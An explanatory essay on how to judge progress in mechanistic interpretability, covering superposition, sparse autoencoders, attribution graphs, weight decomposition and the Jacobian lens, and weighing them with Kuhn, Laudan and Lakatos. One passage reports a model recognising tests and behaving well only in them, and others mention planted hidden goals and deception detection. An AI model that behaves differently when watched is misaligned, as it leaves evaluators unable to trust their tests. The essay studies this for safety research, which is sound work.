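# Measuring progress in interpretability when each finding opens more questions

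## What does mechanistic interpretability study, and why is its progress hard to judge?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units with adjustable numbers on the connections between them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large neural networks. Engineers choose the training procedure, but training sets the numbers, billions of them in a large model, and nobody writes down what they should compute. The people who build a model can therefore measure what it does without knowing how it does it.

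In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the interpretability gap. Many researchers want to close it to make models safer. A model can pass a behavioural test by using a shortcut or picking up on a clue in the test, and its outputs alone may not show how it passed. But Barez and colleagues say the assumption that looking inside models makes them safer is largely untested.

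### Neurons, features and circuits in one small example

A network that sorts photographs has units arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the layer before. The layers between the photograph and the final answer are called hidden layers, and a unit in one of them is a neuron. The number a neuron outputs for a given photograph is its activation. Researchers also use "activations" for the whole list of these numbers at one layer. The weights are the adjustable numbers on the connections. Each weight sets how much one neuron's output counts in the sum that a neuron in the next layer computes.

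Suppose one neuron responds to windows and another to wheels. A neuron in the next layer can detect cars by adding their activations, each with a weight of 1, subtracting 1.2, and outputting the result, or zero if the result is negative. A side view of a car gives 0.9 for windows and 0.8 for wheels, so the neuron outputs 0.9 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.5. It outputs zero for a bicycle, which gives 0.8 for wheels and zero for windows, and for a house, which has windows but no wheels.

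In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) traced a car detector in an image network back to the window and wheel detectors that feed it. They proposed that researchers study individual neurons and weights as patiently as biologists study cells.

In the example, "has wheels" is a feature, which means a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents. The window neuron, the wheel neuron, the car neuron and the two weights make up a circuit, which is a subset of the network's parts and connections that somebody proposes as the mechanism of one behaviour. A circuit is therefore a hypothesis that can be wrong.

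Most neurons do not stand for just one thing. If they did, the work would be long but straightforward. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. In Olah and colleagues' example, the network spread a car feature over neurons in the next layer that respond mainly to dogs.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Suppose the next layer of the photograph network has four neurons and has to carry six features. Each feature adds 1 to its own pair of neurons:

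| Feature | Neurons |
|---|---|
| cars | 1 and 2 |
| dogs | 1 and 3 |
| boats | 1 and 4 |
| trees | 2 and 3 |
| faces | 2 and 4 |
| printed text | 3 and 4 |

Neuron 1 now responds to cars, dogs and boats, so it is hard to interpret on its own, but the pattern across all four neurons still identifies the feature. Researchers call such a pattern a direction in the activations; the direction for cars is (1, 1, 0, 0). The network can now represent more features, but it sometimes confuses them when several appear together. This is tolerable if most features are absent from most photographs.

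Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

### Four tools

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It takes in the four activations and has to rebuild them from a dictionary of, say, six entries, with a penalty for using many entries at once. If training goes well, one entry becomes active on cars and another on dogs, even though the network receives no labels. A person or a language model then names each entry by looking at the photographs that activate it. Researchers have extracted dictionaries with millions of entries from large models this way.

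To build a probe, a researcher starts with a property, such as whether a photograph contains a car. They collect photographs with and without cars and train a simple classifier to distinguish them using only the network's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but this does not show that the network uses it.

Ablation tests whether a network uses a neuron by switching that neuron off. Setting the wheel neuron to zero while the network processes the car image lowers the sum to 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1.2, so the car neuron also drops to zero. Researchers often substitute the neuron's average activation, or its activation on some other input, instead of zero.

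In steering, researchers add or subtract a direction in the activations while the model runs. Adding (1, 1, 0, 0) while the network processes a photograph of an empty road should make it output "car".

The same tools work on language models, which have some extra components. Nearly all language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of short pieces called tokens, so each neuron has one activation per position in the text. At every position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, while blocks of ordinary neurons transform the information at each position.

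In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied how a model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found features for Dallas, then Texas, then the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

### A complete account, or enough to be useful

People in the field want two different things from these tools, and much of the disagreement about progress comes from confusing them.

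One aim of mechanistic interpretability is to explain completely how a model works. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends this aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that future systems will probably differ a lot from present ones, so a safety technique is more likely to keep working, or at least to give warning before it fails, if researchers understand why it works.

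Gao proposes two tests, one for features and one for circuits. For a feature, researchers write an explanation of when it is active, predict its activations from that explanation alone, substitute the predictions for the real activations, and check whether the model still performs as well. For a circuit, they check that the proposed parts are both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. Both tests measure faithfulness, which is how closely a proposed explanation reproduces what the model computes. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest versions that Gao's side can think of, so researchers use looser versions and try to tighten them over time.

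Gao sees the zero as somewhat good news, because a measure on which nobody scores near the top leaves plenty of room to show improvement. A commenter on the essay doubted that the goal makes sense, arguing that no human can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even to answer one question with certainty, the commenter argued, a person would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the network that might make the answer wrong. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, OpenAI called its own work in this direction "a very ambitious bet" and conceded that the path to its most powerful models is long.

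The other aim is partial knowledge that is good enough for a safety task. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind described this aim in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), where they announced that their team had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. They measure progress with proxy tasks, which can be measured on today's models and stand in for safety goals that nobody can test directly. They judge a proxy task by whether success at it would persuade a researcher that they were closer to the real goal.

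Finding a hidden goal is one such task. In an auditing game, one team trains a secret objective into a model and other teams try to discover it using any method they choose.

Anthropic's existing tests found misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a rate of 0%, which looked too good. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This was a success by the pragmatic standard, because the subtraction partly repaired tests that had stopped working. But it counts for little by Gao's standards, since nobody had explained how the model recognises a test or what it does next.

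Conversely, Barez and colleagues warn that a mechanism can pass every causal check and still give no reliable control over the behaviour, for instance because other parts of the network take over when someone interferes with it. A result can therefore advance one aim without helping the other.

### No answer key

Both aims share a difficulty. With most explanations of a real model, nobody has the right answer to compare them with.

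Suppose all four activations in the four-neuron layer equal 1. A sparse autoencoder can rebuild that list perfectly as cars plus printed text (a car with a number plate), as dogs plus faces (a dog with its owner), or as boats plus trees. Each version has zero error and uses two entries, so we can't use error or sparsity to choose between them. In this example we could look at the photograph, and we know the six features because they are made up, but nobody has the list of features for a language model. Barez and colleagues conclude more generally that an autoencoder may rebuild the activations by a process the model itself does not use, and that an entry with a coherent label may play no part in the model's later computation.

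Very small networks have also been hard to explain. In mathematics, a group is a collection of moves, such as all the ways of shuffling five cards, in which one move followed by another always equals some move in the collection. Several teams studied small networks that had learned to identify this combined move. According to Barez and colleagues, Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned algorithm in 2023 using representation theory, which turns the moves into matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that a group can be divided into. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both explanations were incomplete and gave a broader one that includes them. The first two explanations fell short even though the work was careful, the networks were tiny compared with a chatbot, and the task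 has a complete mathematical theory.

There may not even be a single right answer. One researcher may describe a circuit by which positions attend to which, another by the underlying matrices, and both descriptions may fit every experiment. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field shares no formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, say the same of a valid interpretation. They therefore ask a narrower question, whether two models share an interpretation, which their method estimates without having to specify that interpretation.

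Researchers can also create a known answer to look for by training one odd behaviour into an ordinary language model. The result is called a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. This helps, although ordinary training still leaves them unsure which algorithm the network learned. Forcing a particular algorithm on the network removes that doubt, but the result may not resemble anything that ordinary training produces.

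*How to train your model organism* (2026) compares what earlier studies checked. Six of them reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but only one of the six fully reported whether the model's activations, which most interpretability tools read, still looked natural. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) adds that how interpretable such a model is depends strongly on the training method, so a tool's good score may partly reflect how the test was made.

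### No scoreboard

People who build more capable models test each new idea on a public set of mathematics or programming problems and drop it if the score does not rise. They can make progress even when they are careless about theory, because the score exposes their mistakes. Interpretability researchers have no public score for how well they understand a network's internals. An appealing but false explanation can last until someone devises and runs a stricter test, and by then other people may have built on it.

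Researchers have scores for particular kinds of interpretability work, but they can't combine them into a single score because nobody has a way to convert one score into another. They compare sparse autoencoders by how well they rebuild activations and how few entries they use, and circuits by how much of a behaviour they cover or by faithfulness.

Even a single score can be hard to interpret. Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders, and the field's designs achieved lower error at a given level of sparsity. Looking back, the researchers could not say what a lower but still non-zero error meant, or how low it had to be for any purpose. They think they would have learned faster from proxy tasks.

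*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) grades four families of methods on three general scientific standards: whether their claims are falsifiable, whether they are reproducible, and whether they support predictions. None clearly passes all three. Probes pass on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two, while sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility.

### Convergence and accumulation

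Convergence here means that successive findings agree with one another, narrow the remaining questions, and support better predictions and decisions. Findings can accumulate without doing any of this. A laboratory could train a new sparse autoencoder every month, name another ten thousand features, and publish each batch with the questions it raises. If a second laboratory divided the same model's activations differently, and nobody could tell which division better predicted the model's behaviour, researchers might not understand the model any better despite having more named features.

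Some familiar signs do not distinguish a healthy science from a stuck one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT and elsewhere, sets out what the field does not know. Either kind of science could produce such a list. Barez and colleagues count six separate research programmes with different goals, but this does not settle much either, since different programmes can still arrive at compatible findings. The history of the group-operation networks is more informative. Each account corrected the one before, and the latest covers both its predecessors. This is the kind of narrowing the definition requires, though on a very small problem.

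Five measures can help tell convergence from accumulation, each of them imperfectly:

- The share explained is how much of a model's activations or performance survives when an explanation stands in for the real computation.
- Agreement is whether separate analyses of the same model arrive at the same features and circuits.
- Prediction is whether an explanation lets someone say in advance what the model will do on inputs that nobody has tried.
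- Practical success is whether a method does a job, such as detecting deception, better than the baseline, meaning the simplest existing method for that job.
- Use in safety decisions is whether a finding from inside a model has changed what its developer did about testing, restricting or releasing it.

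## Which questions have its main findings settled, and which have they raised?

Many of the field's best-known results form a chain, in which each finding partly answered one question and raised another. The chain begins with *Zoom In*, in which Olah and colleagues studied an image network. One question at the time was whether people could understand the inside of a trained network at all. The paper's car circuit showed that they could understand some of it.

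They also found polysemantic neurons, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such a neuron makes circuits hard to read. If a large weight connects it to a neuron in the next layer, nobody can tell from the weight alone whether the connection matters for cats, cars or both. So the next question was why these neurons exist.

Olah and colleagues proposed superposition on the evidence of a car feature that seemed to spread over dog neurons. Nick Cammarata, one of those colleagues, now rejects that interpretation, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that nothing later in the network reads that combination of neurons.

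### Superposition in toy networks

It was also unclear whether a network could learn superposition at all. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on made-up data, so they knew every feature in advance. Each network compressed a list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx and was trained to rebuild x as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). W is a matrix of weights, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

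Suppose h has two numbers and x has five features. The network can store all five features by placing their directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is present, its own direction reads 1, its two neighbours read about 0.31 and the two far directions read about −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative constant removes the 0.31s.

The scheme fails when features appear together, a problem researchers call interference. If the features at 0 and 144 degrees are both present, each has a reading of only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the absent feature between them has a reading of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62.

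*Toy Models of Superposition* showed that networks can use superposition and do so when features are rare enough. It also reported that the switch into superposition is abrupt and that the features settle into regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. The researchers thought it very unclear what carries over to real networks. Their work left open whether language models also use superposition and how to undo it.

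### Dictionaries of features

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic took up the second question in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), using a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer. It had more than 4,000 entries, and separate entries were active on DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. A person who did not know which was which scored entries and neurons for interpretability. The entries scored much higher, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14.

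The team thought that the main obstacle to interpreting large models was now engineering rather than science. The engineering went well. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with up to 34 million entries on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when the researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge constantly.

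Dictionary learning works on large models, but applying it to them raised new scientific problems. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, yet researchers found entries for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They could not say how many entries a complete dictionary would need.

### Splitting, absorption and circles

A larger dictionary can add features that a smaller one missed, but it also often replaces a broad entry with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Even in the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of entries for the word "the", with different ones for physics and for mathematics. In the extreme case, a dictionary could give every training example its own entry (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*). It would then have memorised the data without revealing anything about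 how the model works. Researchers therefore cannot find the number of features in a model by enlarging the dictionary until nothing new appears.

Chanin and colleagues described a related problem in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They looked for dictionary entries that represent a word's first letter. An entry for "starts with S" would be active on most such words but not on a few, such as "short". The dictionary also had an entry for the word "short", and that entry had absorbed the spelling information.

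This happens because training penalises active entries. With separate entries for "short" and "starts with S", the autoencoder needs both to rebuild the activations for "short". If the "short" entry also contains the direction for "starts with S", one entry is enough. A person who used the spelling entry as a detector would miss some words, such as "short", that its label suggests it should catch. The same could happen with an entry labelled "deception", where the misses would matter more.

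Some features are not single directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. A circle suits questions such as which day comes two days after Saturday, because the answer wraps around to Monday. Moving the activation to another point on the circle changed the model's answer accordingly. Researchers at Anthropic later found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line of text along a curve. A sparse autoencoder can only approximate a circle or curve with a set of straight directions, so some apparent feature splitting may come from dividing one curved feature into several directions.

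Under the linear representation hypothesis, adding a direction adds a concept, and adding more of it makes the concept stronger. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that made a model do four different tasks at four different strengths, and two vectors that each worked for their own task but whose sum steered the model towards an unrelated one. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they show what a network can do with a direction but are weaker evidence about the directions that arise in ordinary text. They are still a good reason to test every steering result at the strength someone will use.

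By this stage, researchers had to define what would count as a feature and decide whether features were the right units to look for before they could say what the model's features were.

### Following a computation from input to output

A dictionary lists parts without showing how they work together. Anthropic's researchers addressed this in 2025 with attribution graphs, the method behind the Dallas and Austin example.

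To diagram the steps from prompt to answer, the researchers train a transcoder, a second network that takes the same input as a block of neurons and predicts the block's output using a few active dictionary entries. They replace all the blocks with transcoders. For one prompt, they then calculate how much each active entry adds to each later entry and delete the connections that contribute little. The remaining entries and connections form the diagram. The researchers can check a step by changing an entry in the original model, as they did when they swapped Texas for California.

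Lindsey and colleagues showed that people can trace some multi-step computations in a commercial model, though they reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their attribution graphs take the attention heads' behaviour as given, so they do not explain why a head attended to one word rather than another. Each graph also covers a single prompt, so it does not show what the model will do on every input, as reading a program's code would.

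A description that holds for every input would have to use the weights between features. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain why this would be hard even with a perfect list of features. The features all pass through the same crowded residual stream. In the five-feature circle, anything that reads one direction also picks up 0.31 of its neighbour, even if the two are unrelated. The result is an interference weight, a connection that is useless or harmful to the model's behaviour but looks like part of a circuit.

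Anthropic's researchers had seen many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They suspected interference but had no further evidence. Turner and colleagues therefore trained a one-layer transformer and scored its connections by how strongly they affected the output and whether they helped. This lets researchers study the problem in a tiny model, but it remains unsolved in large ones.

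### Taking the weights apart

A transcoder computes differently from the block it replaces, so it is hard to say which of the model's own weights are responsible for a computation. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, working in a line of research that began at Apollo Research and continued at Goodfire, break up the weights directly. Their method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), expresses each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in the layer's input and writes one direction in its output.

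For each input, a helper network gives every piece a score between 0 (the model does not need it here) and 1 (it does). Training pushes the scores down so that few pieces count as needed. It also requires the output to stay the same whether the unneeded pieces are on, off or partly on, in any combination. There are too many combinations to try them all, so VPD tests random ones and searches for the one that changes the output most.

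This condition discourages splitting. Suppose a decomposition replaced one real mechanism with a hundred narrow versions and marked only one as needed on each input. Leaving the other ninety-nine on would change the output, because the signal would be much too large and point in the wrong direction.

Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, but only 9,972 were used, with about 205 needed at each position in a text. The number used did not grow when they varied the allowance from half to four times the original, whereas transcoder features kept splitting when transcoders were given more room.

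The strict condition also changed the circuits. On the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The circuit for this prediction had 150 pieces with the search for damaging combinations, but only six with a looser test that just switched the unneeded pieces down together. The smaller circuit had a neat interpretation, in which one path carried the information that a princess is female and another detected a verb that a pronoun often follows. But circuits from the looser test often predict the right word almost every time, much better than the model they are supposed to explain. In a forum summary of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say this casts some doubt on circuits from most other methods, because those methods lack such a search.

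VPD has clear limits. A longer search finds combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces that wreck the output when switched off. Depending on how the researchers switch them off, the remaining pieces predict text about as well as the original model did after 8% to 27% of its training. A commenter on the summary also worried that VPD could miss a mechanism for sustained deception, because it looks for pieces that matter on only a few tokens and such a mechanism might be active on many. Nobody has yet tested this on a model that deceives.

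### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a method for estimating which words an activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later in the text. The method does not require a full decomposition.

The researchers calculate how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would change its final state, at the same position and at every later one. They average the result over positions and over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J for each layer. Averaging keeps a general tendency to produce a word and removes effects specific to any one prompt. To read an activation h, they calculate softmax(W · norm(Jh)), where norm rescales Jh, W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final state into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An older method,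 the logit lens, leaves out J and so assumes that every layer uses the same directions to represent the same things.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. The lens showed words about introspection, along with "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then suppressed the part of the activations that a few of the lens's word directions can describe. The model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex internal reasoning.

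Most of the model's features lie outside that part. The basic lens reads only concepts that fit in one token, and its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, accepts the main claims and predicts that the lens will be a useful but limited tool. Anthropic also published commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, one of which includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the older logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the smallest GPT-2 model and at 22 of 23 layers of the next size up. GPT-2 is a 2019 model and tiny by present standards, so these results need not contradict each other, but they leave open which models the lens suits.

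Researchers improved the noisy early-layer readings within months. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how errors travel back through the network during the calculation, and its readings pick up some concepts that the original missed. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, added a further step that October. They sort a layer's activations into clusters, calculate a separate matrix for each cluster and combine the matrices with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. In results they describe as preliminary, their J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor.

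### Superposition reopened

Much of this work assumed that language models use superposition. In November 2026, Linsefors disputed part of this assumption in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, at least in a well-trained model with little spare capacity.

Part of the argument is that if both the neurons and the residual stream used superposition, interference would create too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. Compression is also more necessary in the residual stream. In the model that Braun and colleagues took apart, the residual stream has 768 numbers at each position, while the four layers have 12,288 neurons that all write to it.

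The remaining evidence comes from VPD, which found fewer working pieces in the blocks of neurons than there are neurons. Even counting the pieces from the attention heads, it found 9,972 pieces, compared with 12,288 neurons. This is suggestive, but it comes from one small model and a decomposition that leaves much of the model's performance unexplained. Linsefors also has a stake in the method, having announced it with Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues.

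A toy network seemed to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, a possible example of computation in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* attributes the network's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training task. The advantage vanished when the researchers removed the mixing.

Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves refute Linsefors, because neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats the two as separate ideas. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that only seems polysemantic. It is active on both a question about a password-cracking tool and a question about who wrote a Gospel, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output (the tool is called John the Ripper). In their samples,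 a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

If Linsefors is right, Templeton and colleagues used dictionaries where superposition occurs and Bricken and colleagues used them where it does not. The 2022 result would still stand, since it showed only that networks can learn superposition. But whether the result from toy networks applies to the neurons of real ones is an open question again.

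### Why a count of open problems gives no measure of progress

The January 2025 survey by Sharkey and colleagues divides reverse engineering into three steps: breaking a network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. Most of the work from *Zoom In* to VPD is about the first step. The survey says that neurons, attention heads and layers are not natural parts, and that dictionary methods lack solid theoretical foundations. Later work has challenged the claim about neurons and has tried to avoid the problem with dictionary methods. Lee Sharkey, the survey's first author, later helped develop VPD.

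Counting the survey's open problems again in a few years would be a poor way to measure progress. Nobody could have listed feature absorption as a problem in 2019, before anyone had trained sparse autoencoders on language models. Its discovery would raise the count, even though researchers learned why a detector they might have relied on has gaps. The count can also fall without anyone learning anything. If researchers give up sparse autoencoders and return to neurons, feature splitting will drop off the list even if nobody understands any better why it happens in autoencoders.

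The number of open questions also depends on how they are grouped. The survey gives one heading to the missing theory behind dictionary methods and another to the way people interact with a model's internals. The first could fill a list by itself, since it includes what a feature is, what shape it has and whether there is a correct number of them. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that researchers also lack a clear account of what a circuit is, and that the real source of confusion is details that look like technicalities. If that is right, one item on the list underlies many of the others.

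Following each question separately is more informative. In the table, "answered" means the evidence settles the question within the stated limits. "Replaced" means researchers now ask a different question because the old one relied on a doubtful assumption. "More precise" means the question is still open, but researchers know better what would settle it.

| Finding | Question settled | Question raised | Status of the raised question, December 2026 |
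|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits and polysemantic neurons in an image network (2020) | Can people understand any parts of a trained network? Yes, some. | Why do some neurons respond to unrelated things? | **More precise.** Researchers now separate what activates a neuron from what it adds to the output. |
| Superposition in toy networks (2022) | Can a network store more features than it has dimensions? Yes, if the features are rare. | Do language models do this? | **More precise.** The dispute is now about the neurons more than the residual stream. |
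| Sparse autoencoder on a one-layer model (2023) | Can a dictionary give clearer units than the neurons seemed to be? Yes, by human ratings. | Does the method work on large models? | **Answered.** It does produce interpretable entries in them. |
| Sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | Can researchers find and steer with features in a commercial model? Yes. | How many features does the model have? | **Replaced** by the question of what counts as a correct unit. |
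| Feature splitting and absorption (2023–2024) | Can people trust an entry's label to cover every case? No. | Can any method avoid splitting? | **Answered** for small models, by VPD. Open for large ones. |
| Circular and curved features (2024–2025) | Is every feature a single straight direction? No. | Which shapes do models use, and how can a method find them? | **More precise,** with a few known shapes but no general method. |
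| Attribution graphs (2025) | Can people trace several steps of reasoning in a commercial model? Yes, on some prompts. | Can one description cover all inputs? | **More precise.** Interference weights are one identified obstacle. |
| Decomposition of the weights (2026) | Can researchers break a language model's weights into interpretable pieces? Yes, in a small model. | Are circuits from looser tests too simple? | **More precise.** The search for damaging combinations provides a test. |
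| Jacobian lens (2026) | Can people read some unspoken intermediate concepts without a dictionary? Yes, mainly in the middle layers. | Can the lens also read the early layers? | **Answered in part.** The R-lens gives clearer readings there. |

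## Does a growing list of open questions mean that a science is failing?

Nearly every finding from *Zoom In* to the Jacobian lens raised a new question. Philosophers have long thought this normal. In section 57 of *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics* (1783), Immanuel Kant wrote that any answer experience gives to questions such as the age and size of the world "always begets a new question". He concluded that physical explanations can never fully satisfy human reason, but he did not mean this as a criticism of physics. He wrote in the same section that people can go on discovering new forces and laws without end, and that natural science does not need whatever lies permanently beyond its reach.

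### How answers produce questions

In *Question Dynamics*, Nicholas Rescher explained how answers lead to new questions. Every question takes something for granted, and a new answer gives people new things to take for granted. Nobody could ask why a neuron responds to both cats and cars until Olah and colleagues had found one that did. Rescher called this erotetic propagation ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Nicholas Rescher*, he inferred from it that scientific inquiry will never end.

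Questions also disappear when they depend on an assumption that turns out to be false. Physicists once asked what the ether was made of, because they believed light needed such a substance to travel through. They dropped the question, unanswered, when they stopped believing in the ether. The question "How many features does this model have?" may disappear for the same reason, because it assumes that there is a fixed number. If researchers drop it because they find that there isn't one, they will have learned something.

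Counting the questions that remain does not help much either. Rescher (2009), in *The Reach of Ignorance*, denied that anyone can measure ignorance. A person doing a crossword knows how many squares are empty, and a geographer who knows the size of the Earth can work out how much of it is unexplored, but a scientist has no such total. Rescher allowed a few exceptions, such as the contents of Boston's 1995 telephone directory. The developer of a neural network has every weight on disk, but that does not make the network another exception, because the weights are not a list of answers to the questions people have, such as why the model behaved well in a test.

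A longer list may even mean that people have noticed more of what they never knew, an irony Rescher (2014) described in *A paradox of cognition*. Rescher thought people can still determine whether they know enough to answer their current questions. This is close to the pragmatic aim that Nanda and colleagues adopted.

Rescher also proposed what he called a law of diminishing returns, in which knowledge grows with the logarithm of information, so going from 1,000 papers to 10,000 adds only as much knowledge as going from 100 to 1,000. As evidence, he noted that the number of major prizes and the size of encyclopedias had grown much more slowly than the scientific literature. The prizes are weak evidence, because committees hand out about the same number each year however much scientists discover. Still, if the law is even roughly right, a field can be healthy while each new paper adds less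 knowledge than the last.

None of this separates a healthy science from a stuck one. Astrologers also have new questions after every failed horoscope.

### Puzzles, problems and predictions

Thomas Kuhn argued that astrology was not a science because, although astrologers had rules and plenty of failed predictions, a failure did not give them a puzzle they could work on and expect to solve. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he described most science as puzzle-solving within a paradigm, a set of shared methods and model solutions from which researchers learn what a good problem and an acceptable answer look like. A long list of puzzles is a healthy sign as long as people keep solving them. Trouble starts when the best researchers fail for years to solve important puzzles and begin to doubt the paradigm.

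This is hard to apply to a field without an agreed paradigm, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often call interpretability "pre-paradigmatic". Researchers can also keep solving puzzles within a framework that is leading nowhere. In 2024 they kept lowering the error of sparse autoencoders at a given sparsity, which looked like ordinary puzzle-solving, but Nanda and colleagues could not say afterwards what the lower error meant.

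Larry Laudan wanted a way to compare theories that did not depend on a shared paradigm. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he proposed adding up the empirical problems that a theory solves and subtracting the anomalies and conceptual problems that it generates, with more important problems given more weight. Conceptual problems include vagueness, internal contradictions and conflicts with other well-supported beliefs. In his view, science progresses when later theories have a better balance of solved to generated problems than earlier ones.

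Laudan used "anomaly" in an unusual sense, to mean an empirical problem that a theory has not solved but a rival has. In his account, an empirical problem that nobody has solved does not count against any theory, so many of the open problems that Sharkey and colleagues listed would not count against the field. The missing definition of a feature would, because it is a conceptual problem.

The weak point is that problems can be counted in different ways. Absorption could count as one problem, or as a separate problem for every word that a spelling entry misses. Laudan discussed what makes some problems weightier than others, but two rivals could accept everything he said and still disagree on the numbers.

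Imre Lakatos looked instead at what scientists do when a theory runs into trouble. In his 1970 account, the members of a research programme refuse to give up its hard core of assumptions. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) describes how they surround this core with a protective belt of other assumptions, which they keep adjusting in response to threats. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) gives a textbook example. When Uranus strayed from its expected orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where to look and found Neptune.

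Lakatos would call this revision progressive because it predicted a new fact and the prediction came true. A programme is degenerating when its revisions only accommodate failures after the fact. The number of open questions does not matter, so a programme can have dozens of anomalies and still be progressive if its revisions keep leading to discoveries.

The result of Lakatos's test comes late, though. Astronomers later proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but it did not exist. The two proposals had looked equally reasonable at the time. A degenerating programme can also recover, and Lakatos set no time limit, so a funder cannot use the test to decide when to stop paying.

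### Both tests on sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are a good test case because researchers have repaired them so often. *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared in 2023, and *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) proposed another repair, for autoencoders that allow a fixed number of active entries. The hard core is roughly the claim that a model's activations are sums of a few directions from a large dictionary and that each direction is a feature. The dictionary size, the penalty and the training method belong to the protective belt.

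The simplest repair is a larger dictionary. Laudan would give it credit for the extra features it finds, but subtract something for a conceptual problem: it also splits features, and nobody had a principled way to choose its size. Lakatos would approve at first, because the programme implied that the method would work on a commercial model, and it did. But when a researcher says that the feature for a London borough is missing because the dictionary is still too small, the revision only explains away a failure. Nobody knows how many entries would be enough, so researchers could explain any missing feature this way.

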